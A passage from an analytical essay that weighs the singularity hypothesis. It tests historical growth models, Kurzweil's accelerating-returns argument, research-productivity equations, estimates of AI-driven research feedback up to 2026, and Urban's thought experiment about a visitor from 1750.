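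Kremer's other test relies less on the shape of the curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more technology, larger areas should then have advanced faster. By 1500, on his figures, Eurasia and Africa had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants had simpler tools than the mainland's, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

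In a fuller version of Kremer's model, incomes rise above subsistence once technology advances fast enough, and people have fewer children beyond a certain income, so the model does not predict an infinite population. The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s therefore counts against the simple hyperbola but does not refute his account of the earlier acceleration. Ediev similarly allows that the doomsday formula may have worked for so long because of real feedback between population and knowledge.

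Output can keep growing after population stops growing. For this reason, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, models world output over the past twelve thousand years. Leaving aside a small constant term, the growth rate in the model is s · Y^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

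Roodman's main addition was randomness. In his model, a shock changes the size of the economy and thus its later growth, whereas a smooth curve treats the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution as temporary departures from a fixed path. Shocks can therefore hasten or delay the explosion, the point at which modeled output becomes infinite, and the model gives a range of dates for it, with a median in the 2040s. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and he explores variants in which damage to natural resources turns growth into collapse.

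Recent growth doesn't fit Roodman's model well. Without the random shocks, an economy with B = 0.55 and an explosion in 2045 would be growing by about 10 per cent a year in 2026, three times the actual rate. Growth has been slow since 1973, which is a long time to attribute to unlucky shocks, and these are also the decades with the best data.

### Growth in steps

The world economy may not have accelerated smoothly. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) divided two million years of world output into growth modes, long periods that each have one typical growth rate. His best-known fit has three modes, with output doubling every 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, every 909 years for farmers and every 6.3 years for industry.

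The last figure describes the industrial mode on its own. It implies growth of more than 11 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's fit, industry depends on farming as a complement, so today's economy is still a mixture and grows more slowly than its fastest-growing part.

Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 140 at the second. Another transition of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. At 3 per cent growth, doubling actually takes roughly 23 years, which would fall to between one and two months. Hanson also used how much output grew in each mode to guess when the next might begin. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each, and it has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so a new mode could begin within the century.

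Hanson himself said the data only "weakly" suggest this, and there are just two transitions to generalise from. The model describes growth before and after each transition but doesn't explain why a third would occur. It is also very hard to refute, because a hundred more years of ordinary growth would show only that the industrial mode was longer than its predecessors.

### Growth by constant amounts

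*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) reached a very different conclusion from better data over a much shorter period. It found that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as most growth models assume. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined labour and capital that produce it. Economists often use it to measure technology because it captures growth that does not come from more workers or machines.

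Philippon used earlier postwar data for the United States to forecast later productivity, and linear forecasts were more accurate than exponential ones. He found similar results for other rich countries. Steady linear growth would look like a slowdown to an economist who expected exponential growth. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent fifty years later, when it stands at 200.

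Even if productivity grows linearly, living standards can rise by increasing amounts, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital per worker. In the standard growth model, if capital earns a third of income, output per worker eventually rises in proportion to productivity raised to the power of 1.5. Income per worker then curves slightly upward, but its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

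Over longer periods, the slope of the line changes. Philippon found that the yearly gain increased around 1930 in the United States, and found earlier breaks in Britain in the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. As with the breaks that Wang and colleagues found in the literature, growth would accelerate in the long run if each new slope were steeper than the last. Philippon's result therefore rules out very little about the next century unless one knows when the next break will come, which his model cannot predict.

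### Why one record fits several curves

Hanson's steps and Kremer's hyperbola are more similar than they look. On a hyperbola, when an economy has grown by a factor of 200, its growth rate has also risen by a factor of 200. In Hanson's fit, each mode enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred, and the next mode's growth rate was a hundred or more times higher. Steps of those proportions follow the hyperbola's overall path. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether growth was speeding up in the middle of the farming era, but the estimates for those centuries are consistent with either a doubling or a fall.

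Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the evidence for continuous acceleration between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution is weak, so the case for it relies on one large jump in growth that other theories explain equally well. This seems right, but it does not establish Hanson's alternative, because the poor data are also weak evidence for a constant rate.

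Even when the curve's general form is settled, a change in one constant can offset a change in another. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the doomsday formula, notes that the fit still looks reasonably good with infinity set around 2100 and k at 1.17. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling and also gets a reasonable fit. The starting date matters just as much. Birchenall points out that an observer in 200 BC who extended the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This is the opposite of the reassuring story about Charlemagne because it extrapolates from a different period.

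The data for recent decades are good, but they cover too short a period to distinguish slow exponential growth from linear growth. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 1 per cent a year reaches 122 after twenty years, while one that adds 1 point a year reaches 120. Many later revisions to economic statistics are larger than this difference. World population grew from four billion in about 1974 to eight billion in 2022, adding a billion roughly every twelve years. A straight line describes this half-century well, though hardly anyone in 1960 proposed linear growth.

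### The next fifty years

These small differences in fit lead to very different forecasts. If world output keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, it will be 4.4 times as large in 2076 as in 2026.

If Philippon is right that productivity rises by the same amount each year, and that amount is 1 per cent of today's level, productivity will be 50 per cent higher after fifty years, compared with 64 per cent under exponential growth. Once capital has adjusted, output per worker will have risen by about 84 per cent instead of 111 per cent. People would be much richer in either case, and for most of the period it would be hard to tell which model was right.

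Hanson's model matches ordinary exponential growth until a new growth mode begins. After that, an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in its first year. Roodman's median path has no value for 2076 because it becomes infinite before then. In his model, the explosion can come later, but growth cannot settle at a steady 3 per cent.

Kremer's mechanism suggests a slowdown if ideas continue to come from people. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. The peak may come sooner. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that fertility is probably already below replacement level, although Nautilus, citing the World Bank, puts it just above. Von Foerster's formula treated accelerating growth as permanent,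 and Birchenall warns against treating low birth rates the same way. He is similarly cautious about AI, where rapid progress may be real without leading to endless acceleration.

By 2026 it is clear that a single exponential cannot describe the last thousand years of output, and that the hyperbola no longer describes population. Kremer's account of the centuries before 1960 still holds, though much of its early evidence is guesswork. Hanson's steps fit everything observed so far, mainly because they predict so little. Roodman's explosion date is still ahead, but each year of 3 per cent growth makes it less plausible. Philippon has the best evidence for rich countries since the 1930s, but he says the least about what might change the slope.

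Premise 2 is that growth has been exponential or faster. Over the last millennium as a whole, world output grew faster than exponentially, but it has not done so since 1973. Even during the postwar boom, it grew more slowly than the doubling every ten years that Kurzweil assumes for the rate of progress. The trend conclusion holds only if output growth accelerates again, or at least if knowledge is accelerating while output is not. Population growth is unlikely to cause the acceleration this time, so it would have to come from technology that speeds up the development of new technology.

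## Why knowledge might speed up its own growth

Ray Kurzweil believes that technology has always worked this way, and his law of accelerating returns is the best-known defence of premise 3, that whatever drove past growth will continue to drive it. He applies the law to evolution in general, arguing that each stage takes less time because it uses the more capable methods produced by the stage before. On his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands. Humans then sped up the process by inventing tools, which they could change faster than evolution could change bodies. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

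The law also depends on a new technology taking over whenever an old one stalls. Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the improvement continued through all four changes. It also sped up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to one every year by 2000.

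Four successful handovers are good evidence about computing, but progress in some other technologies has stalled. Trains replaced horses and aircraft replaced trains, yet today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde was faster, but it last flew in 2003. Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process has almost unlimited resources because it builds on its own growing order and draws on a varied environment, which for technology includes human ingenuity and changing markets. Aircraft designers had these resources too, so having them doesn't guarantee a successor.

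Kurzweil also gives a mathematical model. Computing power, V, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = c · W, where c is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, N, which itself grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = c · N · W, and W grows double exponentially. (The solution he prints simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower, but the equation does have the double exponential solution he claims.)

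Kurzweil assumes that doubling knowledge always doubles the rate at which people produce more of it, however much they have already discovered. He fits his formula only to the record of V, his measure of computing power. A weaker feedback combined with a growing number of engineers could produce the same record, and his chart does not count engineers.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The forecast of 20,000 years of progress in this century relies on the broader claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the rate of 2000, the whole twentieth century made 20 years of progress if each decade is counted at its closing rate, or 14.4 years if the rate rises smoothly. Either way, the twenty-first century makes 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, but this follows entirely from the assumption that the rate doubles ten times in a hundred years.

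Kurzweil's shorter-term figures are easier to check. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expected another 20 years' worth of progress by 2014 and the same again in the seven years after that. If the intervals kept halving, from 14 years to 7 to 3.5 and so on, growth would be hyperbolic and progress would become infinite after 28 years, in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled smoothly every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress would take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, so the intervals would shrink more and more slowly. Two intervals are too few to show which curve he has in mind, though his claim that the rate doubles every decade implies the second.

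At that rate, the years from 2000 to 2026 would already have produced about five times as much progress as the entire twentieth century. The twentieth century produced powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear energy and the computer. There is no agreed unit for comparing these with smartphones and language models, but a fivefold lead since 2000 is hard to believe, and it does not show up in output growth.

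Kurzweil's main evidence for the doubling is a plot in *The Singularity Is Near* of milestones such as the first cells and the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next, both on logarithmic scales. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and the points fall close to a straight line.

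The physicist Theodore Modis had assembled thirteen such lists for his paper *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), and Kurzweil's fifteen draw heavily on them. Modis nevertheless became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, objecting to the subjective choice of milestones. The time between milestones measures the pace of change only if all milestones are equally important, and the compilers had only their own judgement to decide importance. They also knew far more about recent events, so a list may count the whole development of farming as one milestone but the telephone and the internet as two, which makes recent progress look faster.

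In his 2002 paper, Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones. He preferred the logistic curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked. In 2021 he added that, if the exponential trend had held, there would have been five new milestones in the previous twenty years, and that he could find none comparable to the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure. This count relies on the same kind of judgement as the original lists, and someone compiling a list in 2026 would probably add language models.

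In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that even with perfectly chosen milestones, the plot would lead up to the present whenever someone drew it. Suppose a historian remembers one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900 and 90 years, so the pace seems to have increased tenfold. A historian in 1750 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in 1750. The line also has the wrong shape for Kurzweil's purpose. If the gap between milestones is proportional to the time remaining until the present, their rate grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite today, rather than doubling every ten years.

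### An equation for ideas

Economists who study the growth of technology avoid milestones. They compare the improvement in a technology with the research that went into it, usually by means of an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
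- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much.
- φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. Better tools raise it, and it falls if people have already found the easy ideas.

Suppose the number of researchers stays constant. If φ is below 1, technology improves without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With φ = 0, technology grows linearly, like the productivity Philippon measured, and with φ = 0.5, it eventually grows with the square of time. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's simpler model. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

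A fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth only if φ is exactly 1, and nobody has found a reason why it should be. Exponential growth is much less surprising if the number of researchers, L, can grow. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, the last factor shrinks as A rises, but a rising L can make up for it. The two effects balance when technology grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 4 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology starts to fall.

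### Why each improvement takes more work

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For Moore's law, they divided semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35 per cent a year. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research produces, therefore halved about every ten years.

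"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports declines in research productivity in almost every area it examines. In the United States as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has not risen, and the paper estimates that research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. He cites the American drug industry, which won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s. Stricter regulation probably explains part of that drop. Farming is a cleaner case. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet the growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

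Another possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones, no relation to the equation's author, calls this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he found that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. A later study found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and did not make up for the late start by being more productive in middle age. Knowledge can thus slow its own growth, at least among people, who each have to learn it from the beginning.

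As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, improvements can still arrive faster even if each one requires more work, provided that the capacity for work grows quickly enough. That capacity has grown through more people, better education and a larger share of the workforce in research. The share can keep rising for some time, but it can't exceed the whole population, and the population itself will probably stop growing this century. So if humans continue to do the research, premise 3 fails in the long run, even if the feedback from better tools doesn't weaken.

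### Letting machines do the research

Machines could remove this limit. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, their number depends on how many computers are available and how efficiently the software runs on them. Write L = C · A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is now the efficiency of the software. With C held constant, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ)

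A better program now adds researchers as well as tools, so growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. With only human researchers, φ alone would have to be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express the same condition with a single number, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort on it doubles. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/(1 − φ), so it is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1.

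If r is 2 and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of automated researchers, so the next one takes only 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, and therefore twice as long. The table shows how this adds up when the first doubling takes 12 months.

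| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | 512 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |

Formally, efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years if r is 1.2 and after about three and a half years if r is 2. If r is below 1, automation may still suddenly speed up progress, because a company could soon run far more automated researchers than it has human employees. Progress then slows again.

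Eth and Davidson compared recent software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers behind it. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months on the same computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at only about 20 per cent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered the evidence for such strong returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

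Moore's law gives an even higher figure. Transistor density grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so r for chips was about 5. Jones's equation therefore implies that automated chip research would accelerate, even though chips are Bloom and his co-authors' most famous case of falling research productivity. That productivity fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, but density rose roughly three-millionfold. If the number of researchers had risen in proportion to density, the fall would hardly have mattered. Thorstad uses the fall as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but he would also need to explain why better chips would not supply more and better researchers.

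Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in step with hardware. Transistor counts that double every two years grow 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a problem for any forecast that infers intelligence directly from a hardware trend. The objection is weaker against Eth and Davidson, whose A measures only how much work the software gets out of a given computer. The acceleration they describe could come from a huge number of researchers who are no cleverer than before.

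### What could stop the loop

Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and software cannot produce more chips. If experiments account for half of all research inputs and the chips available for them stay fixed, total research effort grows only with the square root of software efficiency. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This helps only if small experiments are informative. Much of the measured progress in algorithms has appeared only in very large training runs, so researchers may need more and more computing power to find the next improvement.

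Another limit is the time it takes to build each new system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this limit changes the mathematics. In Jones's equation, each improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a real system has to be designed and trained before it can do research. Ord calls the time between one system and its successor the generation time. Suppose that it is always a year, and that each system adds the square of its own ability to its successor. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability is finite at every date, whereas in the continuous version of the equation it reaches infinity in a finite time.

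For a true singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design their own successors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. No real training run or chip factory can keep speeding up like that for ever. Ord concludes that once the loop has a minimum length, an intelligence explosion without a singularity is the normal case. An increase from 1 to 1,806 in four years would still be dramatic, but there would be no date at which growth becomes infinite, as there is with a hyperbola.

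More broadly, Thorstad doubts that the acceleration could last long enough. Advocates of the singularity usually expect machines that exceed humans by several orders of magnitude. In a model he takes from Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Even if r starts above 1, it would have to stay there through all those doublings, while easy improvements run out and some components approach their limits. Thorstad thinks this claim needs very strong evidence, and he is right that the first few doublings are weak evidence about the twentieth. But Eth and Davidson's scenario would transform AI research long before that, so his argument works better against infinite growth than against a few years of very fast growth.

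### How strong the loop was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the figures that AI laboratories have begun to publish on how much their systems contribute to their own research. Anthropic's engineers estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that each engineer merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about how to continue a research project, Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

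These figures show rapidly growing use, but most of them do not measure progress. Lines of code resemble the publication counts of earlier centuries, which rose with the number of researchers and the ease of publishing. The 100-fold increase is in what goes into research, and if discoveries do not increase to match, it is a sign of falling returns. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that engineers find hardest to hand over. On benchmarks, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still often fail at complicated debugging.

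Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, try to work out whether such gains are large enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress speeds up even if companies add no more people or computers. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so they set this to 1.
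- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, in units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many AI benchmarks.
- The remaining number is the increase in research effort from one extra point on that index. The paper found almost no direct evidence on it.

The product exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

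Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the fourfold increase that Anthropic's engineers reported. AI models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies could not yet clearly show that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop thus has around 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains.

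The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses the same economic model, and much of the difference could come from how far one trusts the engineers. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If these figures replace the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the loop is 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

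Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies. But he argues that sustaining the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold increase. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is 2.1, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and a fourfold gain over 16 points would be enough. But their assumed growth in research effort is probably too low for the period since companies began using AI agents on a large scale, and faster growth would lower the return again.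 Because the result depends so much on one uncertain input, it can't establish whether acceleration is years away or has already begun.

The loop's strength also isn't fixed. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to engineers to writing much of their code, so the latest models may well add more per point than the early ones. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, although they had considered several reasons why one might not last.

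Eth and Davidson's more optimistic result is about a later stage, when AI does all the research. If every doubling of software efficiency then doubles total research effort, growth in Cunningham and colleagues' model speeds up when the return to research is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Their own estimate of the return is almost exactly 1, so the available data don't clearly show whether growth would speed up under full automation. With a fixed supply of chips, it would slow down.

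Acceleration could also stay confined to a few kinds of work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI improves only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress can also be uneven across fields. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, and those skills may be enough to improve algorithms but not to run a hospital or test a drug. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected a productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

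## The observer from 1750

Premise 4, that an observer in 1750 could not have comprehended the present, owes most of its appeal to Urban's story of a future that would kill a visitor. Executives who expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years are imagining a much less drastic change.

In Urban's story, a traveller goes to 1750, when nobody had electric power and horses provided most land transport, and brings a man back to 2015. The man sees cars on a motorway and talks to people who were across the ocean earlier that day. He hears a concert from fifty years ago and holds a phone that takes pictures and shows his position on a map. Nobody has yet told him about the internet, nuclear weapons or general relativity. Urban thinks words like "shocking" are too weak, and that the man might really die.

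The man then goes home and brings someone from the year 1500 forward to 1750. The visitor learns startling things about space and physics and has to revise his map of the world, but everyday life is familiar enough that he survives the shock. For the shock to be fatal, the man from 1750 must go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, and fetch a hunter-gatherer who has never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. If the hunter-gatherer then tries the same thing with someone from 24,000 BC, that visitor will find little to surprise him in 12,000 BC. The hunter-gatherer has to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language, to get the same effect.

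Urban calls the amount of progress that would make a visitor from the past die of shock a Die Progress Unit, or DPU. He estimates that one unit took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming began, and then only a couple of hundred years, or 265 counting from 1750 to 2015. He presents the shrinking intervals as an example of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

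### The unit as a measurement

Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a later talk, describes the unit as tongue-in-cheek, but not entirely. Urban seriously concludes from it that the present is an abnormal time, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

The second interval is about 8 times shorter than the first, and the third is about 45 times shorter than the second. If the next interval shrinks by a factor of 8, it will last 32 years and end in 2047. If it shrank by a factor of 45, it lasted six years and ended in 2021. If the factor kept growing as it did from 8 to 45, the next interval lasted thirteen months and was over by early 2016.

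The inputs are also imprecise. From 12,000 BC to 1750 is about 13,750 years, not 12,000, though correcting this only changes the two main dates to 2020 and 2051. The figure of "over 100,000 years" matters more because it is a minimum. Most archaeologists think people were using fire at least 400,000 years ago. Using 400,000 years as the first interval raises the first factor from 8 to 33 and moves the later date from 2047 to 2023.

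Urban's expectation falls inside the wider range. He wrote that if Kurzweil is right, people might be as amazed by 2030 as the man from 1750 was by 2015. He based this on Kurzweil's rates of progress, not on his own three intervals, which could have supported almost any date in the first half of the century. In the talk, he also cited median expert forecasts of 2040 for human-level general AI and 2060 for superintelligence. On those dates, the next fatal shock would come ten years before AI reaches human level, so it is unclear what would cause it.

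Someone brought from 2015 to 2026 would be astonished to hold a long conversation with a computer. But he would still know how to cross the road, unlock a phone and catch a plane, so the predicted date of 2021 was wrong. The predicted date of 2030 could still prove right, but only if a great deal changes in the next four years.

The intervals also do not fit exponential growth. If a DPU is a fixed multiple of existing progress, such as a hundredfold increase, exponential growth makes every interval equally long. If it is a fixed amount of progress, the intervals shrink, but the third must be at least 58 per cent as long as the second, so it would have lasted at least 7,000 years. Intervals that keep shrinking by a constant factor imply hyperbolic growth. Roodman found this pattern in the record of world output, but recent decades do not fit it.

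The result also depends on what counts as shocking. A western European from 1500 would have been a Catholic who believed that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. In 1750 he would find whole kingdoms of Protestants, astronomers certain that the Earth moves, and European colonies on continents he had never heard of. Urban rates this as mild because people still travel by horse. Someone who cared more about salvation than transport might find it more shocking than anything in 2015.

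### Shock, prediction and understanding

The man's collapse could mean that he is shocked by what he sees, that he was unable to predict it, or that he would be unable to understand it even after years of teaching. Only the last would make him a model for people facing superintelligence, which premise 5 describes as something humans cannot comprehend.

The best evidence about shock comes from people who made a comparable jump. In 1911 a man of about fifty, the last of the Yahi people, walked out of the hills near Oroville, California. He had lived by hunting and gathering, mostly in hiding. Anthropologists called him Ishi and took him to San Francisco. According to Theodora Kroeber's *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961), the crowds affected him more than the machines did, and he found an aeroplane mildly amusing. He learned to use the streetcars, worked at the university's museum and made friends.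 He died of tuberculosis five years later. Ishi is only one case, and he was better prepared than a man from 12,000 BC would have been, because he had seen trains from a distance and made tools out of settlers' glass and metal. But modern technology did not kill him, and his case is much closer to a real test of the DPU than anything in the essay.

Shock also depends on how quickly the change comes, and a time traveler doesn't have decades to get used to it. Orville Wright was born in 1871, five years before the telephone, and lived to see jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that AI could make the world unrecognizable within fifty years, but allows that the new world may feel natural to people who live through the change day by day.

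People sometimes fail to predict things they can understand. No physicist forecast X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in late 1895, but within a few months surgeons were using them to look for bullets and broken bones. People can also grasp an idea long before anyone can say what will come of it. In 1753 the *Scots Magazine* printed a letter, signed only "C.M.", that proposed an electric telegraph. It would have one wire for each letter of the alphabet, and a charge sent down a wire would lift a slip of paper at the other end. Some eighty years passed before anyone built a telegraph for everyday use, but the letter shows that people in the 1750s could understand the idea of sending messages by electricity.

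General relativity, the hardest item on Urban's list, relies on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann introduced in 1854. The mathematician Leonhard Euler was 43 in 1750, and in the 1760s he published a pioneering paper on the curvature of surfaces. Students today get from school calculus to general relativity in about five years, and Euler probably wouldn't have needed longer.

Most people in 1750 had far less education than Euler, and many could not read. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied people in Uzbekistan with little or no schooling. He told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many of those who had never been to school declined to answer. They said that they had not been to Novaya Zemlya and that he should ask someone who had. Villagers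 with even a little schooling usually gave the expected answer. The first group lacked a year or two of lessons, but a visitor who met only them might have decided that they were incapable of hypothetical reasoning.

We can also easily hold the man from 1750 to a higher standard than ourselves. Hardly anyone alive can explain how a phone works down to the transistors, so if comprehension requires that, most people in 2026 do not comprehend their own world. If it means being able to use the phone and learn more when necessary, then children manage it, and they start with less knowledge than he has. He would probably learn slowly as an adult, and perhaps be miserable, but he would not have cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to form certain concepts however much time and teaching it gets.

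Premise 4 is therefore plausible as a claim about shock but mostly false as a claim about understanding. When Urban came to superintelligence in his talk, he switched from the man from 1750 to a chimpanzee, and asked his audience to imagine explaining to it how people build a skyscraper. The two cases differ because the man from 1750 has the same kind of brain as the builders.

### What people in the eighteenth century foresaw

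Whether the man could have predicted the present is partly a matter of record, because some of his younger contemporaries tried.

The most ambitious was the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and supporter of the French Revolution who fell out with its leaders. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest, and died in prison in 1794, a year before it appeared. After nine chapters on the past, the book ends with one on the future, which Condorcet defended with an early version of premise 3. Natural science relies on the assumption that general laws stay the same, and he saw no reason why the development of the human mind should be an exception.

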